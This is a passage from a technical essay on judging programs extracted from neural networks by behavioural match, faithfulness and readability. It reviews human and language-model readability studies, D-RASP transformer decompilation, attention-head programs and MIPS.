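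Sun and Toneva also applied the algorithm to name completion, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could also make their activations similar. The comparison needs no written program. However, making the variants required knowing which components lay outside the circuit, so any mistakes in the circuits carry over to the results.

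They support the approach with mathematical guarantees. Let d be the distance between the two networks' activations under the best linear maps, and D the distance between the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. Under their assumptions,

(d - δ1 - δ2 - Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ1 + κ2 + 2ω + d + δ1 + δ2 + Δ

Δ bounds how much the networks' outputs differ, and L limits how much the step from a circuit to its activations can magnify a difference. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. The lower limit means that networks with very different activations have different interpretations if the error terms are small. The upper limit is less informative for abstract programs, because many different networks can implement them. If κ1 and κ2 are both 1, the guarantee allows a distance of 2 even when the activations are identical and every other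 term is zero.

A third guarantee concerns the comparisons in Congruity. Under it, if two networks have different interpretations, variants of the same network will usually be closer to each other than to the other network's variants, unless they vary too much among themselves or resemble the other network's variants by coincidence.

The error term ω reflects the assumption that researchers can recover the relevant differences between circuits from the activations. The terms δ1 and δ2 require the stronger assumption that, at every layer, a linear map can approximately predict the output from the activations and the activations from the output. The three-bit network satisfies this second assumption poorly. Inputs with sums of 1 and 3 both give an output of 1, but their hidden activations, (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 1), are a distance of 3 apart. Any prediction of the activations from the output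 must be the same for both inputs, so it is wrong by at least 1.5 for one of them.

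## Readability: can a person follow and use the program?

A computer can run every test of match and faithfulness without anyone reading the program. Readability requires a reader, and it depends on who that reader is, what they want to do with the program and how long they have. We can write it as a probability:

readability = Pr[a reader from group G completes task K correctly with the program within time T]

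A programmer given COUNT and ten seconds will nearly always predict the three-bit network's output correctly, but someone who has never seen the "mod" operation may do no better than guessing. A readability score should therefore be reported with the group tested, the task and the time limit, because it may not hold if any of these changes.

Short programs are often, but not always, easy to read. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) gives two C programs that list every subset of a set except the set itself. The plain version has 13 lines. The other has only four, but it comes from a contest in which programmers try to make their code as hard to read as possible.

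Familiarity also differs from readability. A reader who recognises COUNT as parity can predict its outputs from memory without following its steps. This saves time when COUNT does compute parity. But if someone changes COUNT so that it returns 0 for 1 1 1, the same reader may miss the exception.

### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations people wrote, that explains a model's decisions. Its output will resemble what a person would say, but nothing ties it to the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. A judge who sees a convincing explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe the explanation describes how the model made the prediction.

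They conclude that researchers should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by people's opinion of it. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can't tell whether the explanation is right, and their approval measures only its plausibility. This argument doesn't apply to interchange interventions, because their results depend on the outputs and not on the researcher's opinion of the program.

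Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that an explanation can help people succeed at a task without being faithful. In a fictional example, a system explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and users have to decide whether to accept each answer. Users who accept everything make the correct decision 80% of the time. Users who learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation could be correct every time, even though the highlighting doesn't show which parts of the text the model relied on.

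*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is an incentive of whoever gives an explanation, not a property of the explanation itself. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding or to assign blame, and sometimes only to persuade. On this view, designing an AI system's explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue. The risk of being misled has grown now that language models can write fluent explanations of anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such an explanation can be coherent and persuasive while missing the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

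### Measuring the text

The easiest ways to measure readability don't require human readers. Rule-extraction researchers have counted rules and conditions since the 1990s. These counts reveal large differences in size, but they depend on which kinds of rule the language allows. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe "M of N" rules, which apply when, for example, exactly m of n conditions are true. The table gives the size of several programs for parity, where the rules list only the cases with an output of 1.

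| program | 3 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| COUNT | 1 line | 1 line |
| TABLE | 8 rows | 1,048,576 rows |
| ordinary if-then rules | 4 rules with 3 conditions each | 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each |
| "exactly m of n" rules | 2 rules | 10 rules |

Each added bit doubles the length of TABLE, while COUNT stays at one line. But length doesn't show how much of a program a reader has to read. To find a single output in the 20-bit TABLE, a person works out the row number and reads one row, which may take little longer than adding up the bits. TABLE is much worse for questions about the whole function. A reader can see at once from COUNT that changing one bit always changes the output. To establish this from TABLE, they would have to compare 10,485,760 pairs of rows.

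Description length is the number of bits needed to write the program down. The 20-bit TABLE needs one bit per entry, or 131,072 bytes, while COUNT fits in a few dozen characters. The length also depends on the language's library. If the library has a parity function, the whole program is one call to it. We could make any network look simple in the same way, by putting all its weights into a library function and calling that. A fairer count would include all the library code the reader doesn't already know, but then the measure depends on the reader.

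Software engineers also use cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of code complexity equal to the number of decision points in a program plus one. COUNT has no decision points, so its score is 1. TABLE also scores 1 if it looks up its entries in a stored array, but the same table for 20 bits scores over a million if we write it as a chain of if statements. Bashir and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Scalabrino and colleagues, which found that no existing metric effectively measured how understandable code is.

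### Measuring what readers can do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict outputs by working through an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of it that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, in which people see an input and the explanation and predict the model's output without access to the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, recommend comparing these predictions with those of people who have no explanation:

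explanation utility = Pr[correct prediction with the explanation] - Pr[correct prediction without it]

Without an explanation, people can only guess the three-bit network's output, and are right about half the time. If COUNT raises their accuracy to 98%, its utility is 0.48. If a network answers "no" on 95% of inputs, even a perfect explanation adds only five percentage points to the accuracy of people who always predict "no".

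Explanation utility depends on both readability and behavioural match. Suppose readers work out the program's output correctly 90% of the time and the program matches the network on 95% of inputs. With two possible outputs and independent errors, the readers predict the network correctly on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of inputs. Their accuracy could be low because the program is hard to follow or because it does not match the network. Researchers can distinguish these causes by comparing the readers' answers with the program's outputs as well as the network's.

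Barez and colleagues similarly define debugging utility by the share of the model's errors that people fix. They also suggest using Cohen's kappa to measure whether different people interpret an explanation alike, although two readers can share a misunderstanding. Such studies are expensive, and Barez and colleagues warn that the readers' expertise can distort the results. An explanation that is clear to researchers who study the inside of networks may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

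### Experiments on the form and complexity of rules

The form of a program affects how well people use it, even when its content stays the same. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared several forms on a credit-scoring task. People answered more accurately with decision tables than with the other forms, and preferred them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions this result alongside one from 1992, in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best form may depend on the task. Decision tables also let people see all the cases together, but only when the tables are small.

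Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules by hand for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, and told participants that a machine-learning system had produced the rules. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or illness. In the three tasks, participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

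The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them among six experiments. They analysed the results of 367 people, excluding the others mainly for answering practice questions wrongly. Each experiment used either meals or medicines and varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts or how often the same conditions appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, either written out each time or defined once under a name. The estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly were as follows.

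| change to the rules | meals | medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.0 seconds longer | 1.2 seconds longer |
| one more item in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds longer | 2.4 seconds longer |
| one more new concept | 5.9 seconds longer | 6.0 seconds longer |
| writing concepts out instead of naming them | 7.9 seconds shorter | 13.0 seconds shorter |
| one more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds longer | 1.9 seconds longer |

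Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because people were instructed to put accuracy before speed. People made more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed fact than when predicting a recommendation, and in the experiments on length they took about 14 to 21 seconds longer.

The result for new concepts matters for extracted programs because an intermediate variable is usually a new named concept. A faithful program may need several of these variables to follow the network's steps, so a less faithful program that computes the output directly from the inputs may be quicker to read. But the experiment probably overstates how much new names slow readers down when they will use those names often. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants could not learn a concept and reuse it. Lage and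 colleagues suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. They also cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes worked through a program faster when they recognised its intermediate concepts.

The exclusions also limit the results to the 41% of participants who could already do the task reasonably well. Rules that slowed these people down by a few seconds might have been too hard for others to follow.

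### A readable model can make errors harder to notice

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The two versions made the same predictions, after rounding, for almost all the apartments. Some participants saw the formula with its coefficients, while the others saw only the features it used and the price it predicted.

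In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group that had no model. For each of 12 apartments, the people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the actual price. As expected, those who could see the two-feature formula predicted its outputs best. But those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who had a model but couldn't see its formula, apparently because eight coefficients gave them more information than they could use.

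Predicting the model's estimates better didn't lead people to use them better. The estimates were more accurate on average than people's own, so people would have gained by staying close to them. Yet those who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's estimates than those given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model. The last apartment had an unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't, even though the bathroom coefficient was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

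Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and two of their experiments support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual.

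The formula in these experiments was the model itself, so it matched the model's behaviour perfectly and was perfectly faithful, and the two-feature version was easy to simulate. The formula still did not help people find an error. The participants were members of the public, and an engineer might do better. But the results show why researchers who recommend a program for finding faults need to test it on that task.

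### A language model as the reader

Because human studies are slow and expensive, Bashir and colleagues proposed using language models as readers. In their LINT score, one language model, the explainer, describes a program in ordinary language. A second, the reconstructor, writes a new program from the description alone, and the score is the similarity between the two programs' behaviour:

LINT = average over programs P of B(P, R(E(P)))

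E(P) is the explainer's description of the program P, the reconstructor R turns that description back into a program, and B measures how alike the two programs behave, usually from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The explainer could get a high score by dictating the code line by line, so it is told not to do this and to write an explanation that someone who can't program would understand. A third model checks the description for programming terms, and if it finds any, the explainer tries again. The reconstructor makes five attempts, and the final score is that of the best one.

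Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. For each of ten simple programming problems, such as sorting a list or finding the first hundred primes, they scored an ordinary C program and an obfuscated one. The ordinary programs all scored 1 and the obfuscated ones all scored 0. For the obfuscated subset program, the explainer described items changing from "normal" to "greater than normal", which it never defined.

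In a second test, the researchers used programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. A computer had written 20 of the programs and people had written ten. The researchers made each program harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on its play. They measured how similar the original and rebuilt programs were by how often the two chose the same actions and, separately, by how often the two had the same results against a fixed set of opponents.

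| programs and measure | original | some useless lines | more useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer-written, same actions | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| computer-written, same results | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| human-written, same actions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| human-written, same results | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as the number of useless lines rises, as they should. But unrelated programs also agree often. When the researchers compared each computer-written program with another chosen at random from the same set, the two chose the same action 73.3% of the time. With the larger number of useless lines, the score was 0.732, so a rebuilt program was no closer to the original on this measure than a random one.

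Using the best of five attempts also raises the score, whereas a person who reads the description once has only one attempt. If the reconstructor has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 - 0.7^5, or 83%.

The experiments show that LINT responds to obfuscation, but they did not compare its scores with those of human readers. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. They point out that the score can be too high because a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. It can also be too low if the model doesn't know the programming language. Lage and colleagues mention George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. A language model can work with far more, so it might accurately describe a list of 500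 rules that no person would finish reading.

LINT scores also depend on the model used to compute them. A stronger model could probably rebuild some of the obfuscated programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read. The first test may also partly measure GPT-4's familiarity with the ten problems, which are common exercises it had probably seen many times in training. For example, it could rebuild a factorial program from the word "factorial" alone.

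A high score doesn't show that the description follows the program's steps. A language model would probably recognise parity in the eight-row TABLE and describe it as checking whether the number of ones is odd. The reconstructor could then write COUNT, and TABLE would score 1 because the outputs agree. LINT is therefore most useful for screening versions of a program, with the model and instructions held constant, before a small number of people test the best ones. Bashir and colleagues warn against optimising for LINT, because a system might then learn to produce descriptions that break the rules.

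### Names make claims of their own

A program's readability often depends on its names, which don't affect how it runs. If we rename the variable c in COUNT to v17, the program's outputs and steps stay the same, so its behavioural match and faithfulness do too, but it becomes harder for a person to follow. If we rename c to number\_of\_ones instead, the program becomes easier to understand because a reader can see from the name what the value means.

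A variable's name can be wrong. Suppose we use the name "majority" for the variable that stores the sum of the three bits, and the program returns majority mod 2. The program still matches the network on all eight inputs, and its interchange intervention accuracy is still 100%. But a reader who trusts the name might expect an output of 1 when at least two bits are 1. That prediction is right only for 0 0 0 and 1 1 1, which is worse than guessing. No test that runs the program can detect the problem, because only the name is wrong.

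To test a variable's name, we have to state what the name means and compare that meaning with the variable's values. For number\_of\_ones, we can count the ones in all eight inputs. For a variable called "sarcastic" in a program extracted from a language model, someone would have to label many sentences as sarcastic or not. The alignment tests in earlier sections don't include this step because they ignore variable names.

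Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, carried out such a test on neural module networks. These networks are not the source of an extracted program but are built to follow one. For each sentence or question, the network runs a short program whose steps are small trained networks called modules. To decide whether "all the dogs are black" is true of two images, it runs

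equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should select all the dogs, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. But training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces the modules to do what their names suggest. If find selects only black dogs and filter passes everything on, the program still counts the black dogs correctly.

To measure what the modules did, Subramanian and colleagues compared the objects the modules selected with those experts had marked as correct for each step in 536 examples. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only from regions that another program had proposed.

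| version of the network | correct final answers | F1 score of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| count module that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| the same, with separate word meanings and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the most correct answers had the least accurate module names. It did almost as well as a comparable network without modules, which was right 71.7% of the time, but its modules rarely selected what their names described. In one example, `find` missed a dog but the answer was still right, because `find` was also doing the job of `filter`.

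The researchers found that one cause was the flexible `count` module, which could see the image features and so could do the work of earlier modules itself. A simpler `count` module had to rely on the earlier modules' selections. Another cause was that the representation of a word such as "dogs" also contained information about the rest of the sentence, so `find` could select black dogs when given just the word "dogs". Hiding the other words from `find` reduced this. The researchers also trained `find` and `filter` on separate examples with known correct selections. Together these changes raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered the share of correct answers by 2.5 percentage points.

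Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to evaluate faithfulness, because the labels show what a model should do rather than what it does. Subramanian and colleagues call their measure "module-wise faithfulness", but they had good reason to use human labels, since "find dogs" is a claim about what people call dogs. A low score can have two causes. The module may be doing something other than its name suggests, or it may be doing what its name suggests badly. In the most accurate version, find scored 0.71 on average for dogs, which were common in the data, but only 0.05 for safety pins. The module may have learned to find objects in general but seen too few pins to find them well, in which case its name is still right. Telling the two causes apart would require examining what the module selects when it is wrong. If find regularly misses brown dogs when the sentence mentions black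 ones, its name is misleading.

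## How published extractions fare on all three criteria

Researchers have recently extracted code from networks ranging from tiny recurrent networks to language models with billions of parameters. They usually measure carefully how well the code's outputs match the network's, but test less thoroughly whether the code computes them the same way. Their main evidence that people can read the code is the code itself.

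### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues translate an entire small transformer, with the same design as GPT-2, into a program and then shorten the program. Programs in their language, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, start with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. A "select" line scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one. An "aggregate" line turns these scores into attention weights and uses them to average a variable. Elementwise operations work as in Tracr's programs, and a "project" line turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

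The translation works because attention scores are products of sums. In the first layer, the activations at each position are the sum of a token part and a position part. If M is the matrix with which a head compares positions i and j, the score is

(token_i + pos_i) \* M \* (token_j + pos_j) = token_i\*M\*token_j + token_i\*M\*pos_j + pos_i\*M\*token_j + pos_i\*M\*pos_j

Each of the four terms becomes one select line. The first line's matrix has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". In the network, the same information is spread over activations that have no individual meaning. The head's output is again a weighted sum, so the next layer can be expanded in the same way.

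The program grows very quickly with depth, because each head adds a new variable for every existing one and each select line compares a pair of variables. One network, with four layers of four heads each, finds the most frequent character in a string. Its variables increase with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, and the full program has 16,201,616 lines. Nearly all of them are the 4 × 2,000² = 16,000,000 select lines in the last layer. The shortened program has three lines. It averages the token markers over the string to get each character's share, turns the shares into scores and picks the highest.

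The published formula for program length gives the larger number, 16,201,616 lines, only if each feedforward layer has already been split into separate functions of one variable. That program is not exact, because a non-linear function of a sum is not generally a sum of functions, so the split is an approximation. With the feedforward layers left whole, the same formula gives 331,700 lines. Huang and colleagues also never write out the long program, because they remove lines in large groups before expanding the rest, but the reduction is still enormous.

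Exactness also requires a change to layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. The standard deviation varies between inputs, so this step is not linear. For example, it turns both (1, -1) and (3, -3) into (1, -1), whereas a linear step would make the second output three times the first. Huang and colleagues replace the varying factor with a trained constant and accept the replacement if the altered network still matches the original on at least 90% of inputs. Their theorem guarantees an exact translation of the altered network, so how well the program describes the original depends on how much the replacement changed the network.

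### Shortening the program

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues give each connection a gate that training can close. The training minimises

loss = (average KL divergence between the original's and the pruned network's outputs) + λ \* (expected number of connections kept)

A larger λ produces a shorter program. A closed gate passes on a constant instead of the real activations, and training finds the constant that best preserves the output. This method, called optimal ablation, is more lenient than using an average. Replacing h2 in the three-bit network with its average gives a 25% match, while the best constant gives 62.5%. Pruning starts with connections between whole components, then moves to paths that run through several heads, and finally to single select lines.

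The next step replaces the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library. One entry makes a position attend to an identical token, and another makes it attend to the previous position. The researchers try the entries in a fixed order and accept the first one that keeps at least 95% of the match reached after pruning. If none does, they retrain the matrix so that its values move towards zero and then towards whole numbers. Library entries replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the elementwise operations in the published programs. A reader has to interpret the rest from heat maps or sample inputs.

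The program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses only library entries and is easy to follow. Each position records the token before it. The program then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token, and outputs the token at that position. Suppose the list is 14 23 6 9 and the network has just written 14. Only the position of 23 has 14 recorded, so the program outputs 23. Earlier researchers had found the same mechanism in language models and called it an induction head.

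Other programs are less readable than their length suggests. One has four lines and recognises brackets nested at most four deep. Its first line averages the tokens so far, its second applies a function f to the averages, and the other two pass on the result. All the difficult work happens in f, for which the library had no entry. Huang and colleagues ran f on 11 sample inputs and inferred a rule, which is that another opening bracket is allowed if

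(opening brackets - closing brackets) < 4 \* (start markers)

The rule includes the start marker because averages give shares, not counts. After a start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The difference between the bracket shares is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another opening bracket is allowed. The rule is clear and plausible, but it is the researchers' reading of f and does not appear in the four lines.

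### What "causally faithful" covers

Huang and colleagues call a decompilation "causally faithful" if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every scored position, so the threshold is stricter for longer outputs. With 100 scored positions and independent errors, a 90% match requires agreement on about 99.9% of positions. But the network that finds the most frequent character gives only one answer per string, so its program can disagree with it on one string in ten and still meet the threshold. The average match across the decompiled networks was 95%.

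This is a threshold for behavioural match, and by it alone COUNT, SEQUENTIAL and TABLE would all be causally faithful to the three-bit network. The D-RASP programs have a better claim to faithfulness. Each variable begins as a specific path through the network, so the researchers know where to find it and don't need to search for an alignment map, which avoids the main danger that the map does the computing. The pruning is also an intervention, and it shows that the network mostly gives the same outputs when the discarded paths carry only constants.

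Refitting weakens this connection. The constants for layer normalisation and closed gates, and the split feedforward functions, all come from training that aims to preserve outputs, not internal values. Retraining the leftover matrices is the most doubtful step, because its loss rewards correct answers to the task instead of agreement with the network. Agreement only determines when to stop, which happens if the match falls below 91% of its value after pruning. If a network gets some rare strings wrong, a retrained matrix may get them right, and the program will then describe a better network than the real one. For networks with almost perfect accuracy, the two aims nearly coincide, so the effect on outputs is probably small, but the effect on the steps is harder to judge.

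An interchange intervention would test the steps directly. For the copying program, one could replace the noted tokens with those from another list, make the same swap on the corresponding path in the original network, and compare the outputs. This test would be unusually easy to run because the location of each variable is known. However, it would not show what the rest of the network does. Pruning finds a set of paths that is sufficient for the outputs, so a four-layer network reduced to three lines may still contain spare copies of the same computation.

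### What a failed extraction shows

The networks learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it stays accurate on the longer inputs. Theorists had conjectured that transformers length-generalise on tasks with short RASP programs, and the extractions support this conjecture. At least one network length-generalised on each of eight algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could decompile such a network for every one of these tasks. They also decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that length-generalised on formal languages. Decompilation failed on the tasks where no network length-generalised, including parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

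Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the networks, which they think probably rely on heuristics that no short program describes. That may be true of many of them, but a failure can also come from the method. The network for brackets nested at most three deep made no errors on the longest inputs, but the method could not decompile it because it needed its original layer normalisation. The networks for depths of two, four and twelve gave short programs, so one probably exists for depth three too, although that particular network may not use it. Another network had to recognise strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0. The failure to decompile it was predictable, because theorists had already shown that a closely related version of RASP cannot express this language.

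The link between generalising and decompiling is also looser across random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 length-generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups differed. On a task that asks for the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, none of the ten networks length-generalised, but two could be decompiled. On a copying task, all ten length-generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

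Whether extraction succeeds also depends on which inputs the program must match. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. These programs can't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs, because the programs don't match the networks there. Making layer normalisation linear left the other three networks with almost no match to their original behaviour, even on the inputs they had handled well. A failed extraction therefore shows that this procedure found no short program for this network on these inputs. Showing that none exists would take a proof or an exhaustive search.

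### Attention heads as Python functions

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) apply a much looser method to much larger networks. They recorded each attention head's weights while the model processed simple children's stories. They then gave a summary of the strongest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for a Python function that predicts the weights from the text. After one round of corrections, they kept the better version of each program. For about $150, this produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and a Llama model with three billion parameters.

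They score a program by its overlap with the real attention weights, called intersection over union:

IoU = (sum of the smaller of the two weights) / (sum of the larger of the two weights)

Both sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head divides its attention as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the IoU is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. Because each token's attention adds up to 1, the IoU is o / (2 - o) when a share o of the attention matches the program's prediction. An IoU of 0.7 therefore means that about 82% of the attention matches.

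Hayes and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama, using the best available program for each head. Their appendix, however, gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT, which reads in both directions, had the lowest scores. For all four models, the programs scored higher than random or uniform attention. These are easy baselines because many heads attend mainly to the first token. A single program that always attends to that token would have been a harder baseline.

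For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for another head. Heads that attend mainly to the first token partly explain this, because hundreds of programs describe that pattern with small variations and there is no reason for a head's own program to rank first. The programs were also often poor descriptions of the heads they were written for. In TinyLlama, the mean IoU was 0.28 with the intended program and 0.67 with the best one.

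Borrowing a program written for another head is legitimate if the only aim is to predict attention, but the program's text then loses some of its value as an explanation, because it was written to account for different evidence. Hayes and colleagues also used the programs' own descriptions to sort heads into types. A head may be labelled syntactic, for example, because a program written for another head overlaps with it slightly more than the alternatives do.

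### Replacing heads that do little

Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models, replacing a head's attention weights with a program's output. They call this an interchange intervention, but it is a component replacement, because an interchange intervention swaps in activations from another input. The network's own weights still determine what information the head copies and where it goes, so the test covers only which positions the head attends to.

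They replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best fit, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama. As a control, they gave each head a program from a different category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads. In a second control, they deleted each head's contribution. Deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama, the effects were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

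Deleting the head is the more informative control. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads with the best fit are largely attention sinks, which attend to the first token when they have nothing to contribute. Removing such a head does almost no harm, and neither does replacing it with a program that attends to the first token. A program from the wrong category does great damage because it makes the head copy information that the network doesn't normally receive from it. That damage shows how harmful misdirected attention can be, but the right program may have only kept the head inactive.

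A fairer measure is the share of the head's effect that the program restores:

recovery = (loss without the head - loss with the program) / (loss without the head - loss with the original head)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.00. If deleting a head raises the loss to 2.01, and replacing the head with a program also gives 2.01, the program has recovered none of the increase. If deleting another head raises the loss to 2.50, and replacing it with a program gives 2.05, that program has recovered 90% of the increase. Only the second program is supported by evidence, even though it raises the loss by 0.05 and the first raises it by 0.01.

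The same issue affects the results on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads, because replacing that many did not clearly lower the scores. But deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each score also comes from only 200 questions and has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so moderate losses could go unnoticed. The perplexity results in GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence for the programs, because replacing heads with programs consistently gave better perplexity than deleting them.

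### Programs that read text where heads read activations

An attention head receives activations from the previous layer, whereas the Python programs receive the sentence itself and may call standard software for grammatical analysis. A program may therefore find the subject of a verb by running a parser, while the head uses information that earlier layers have computed. Both can select the same word, but no step in the program corresponds to any of the head's inputs.

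This matters when someone intervenes in an earlier layer. Suppose an interchange intervention makes the network treat "key" as plural. A head that responds to number may now attend to a different word, but the program still reads "key" and attends where it did before. A model with programs in place of its heads can therefore match the original on ordinary text and still predict the effects of internal changes poorly.

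Replacement is also easier to pass because the program always gets the correct text. When many heads are replaced, the activations in later layers become less accurate. A real head would respond to these errors, but the program is unaffected by them. The program's attention weights for an early token could also depend on words that the model has yet to predict. The instructions forbid a token from attending to later tokens, but they let the program analyse the whole sentence before it sets the weights. Running the program separately on the text up to each token would prevent this.

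### Networks simplified until code can be read off

A researcher can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this with MIPS, a method that trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into Python. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly. It then describes the hidden state h in simpler coordinates. If the network updates its state by h_new = W\*h + V\*x + b, and A is any invertible matrix, the coordinates h' = A\*h follow the update

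h'_new = (A\*W\*A⁻¹)\*h' + A\*V\*x + A\*b

The outputs stay the same as long as the output layer changes to match. MIPS uses this freedom to make as many weights as possible zero or whole numbers, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The effect on readability is striking. One network adds up the last five numbers it has seen. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a program with five variables that start at 198, -11, -3, 483 and 0, and one of its lines is

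next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480

After the simplification, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is a + b + c + d + e. Both programs come from the same network and give the same outputs. Apart from rounding, their variables also carry the same information about the hidden state, because an invertible linear map connects them. The simplification therefore improved readability with almost no loss of behavioural match or faithfulness.

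MIPS then looks for discrete values in the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the states form four tight clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. The program that results is the ordinary method of adding with a carry:

next_output = carry xor s xor t

next_carry = 1 if at least two of carry, s and t are 1

Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers. The clusters are evidence that the network keeps this information, and comparing outputs could not provide that evidence. The labels are partly a matter of choice, since there are 24 ways to assign four pairs of bits to four clusters, and MIPS chooses the assignment that gives the shortest program.

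Michaud and colleagues' method, MIPS, found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so a correct program also matched its network on the test data. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states. Others failed because the network used continuous quantities, for example to find the majority in a list.

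### A transformer built for extraction

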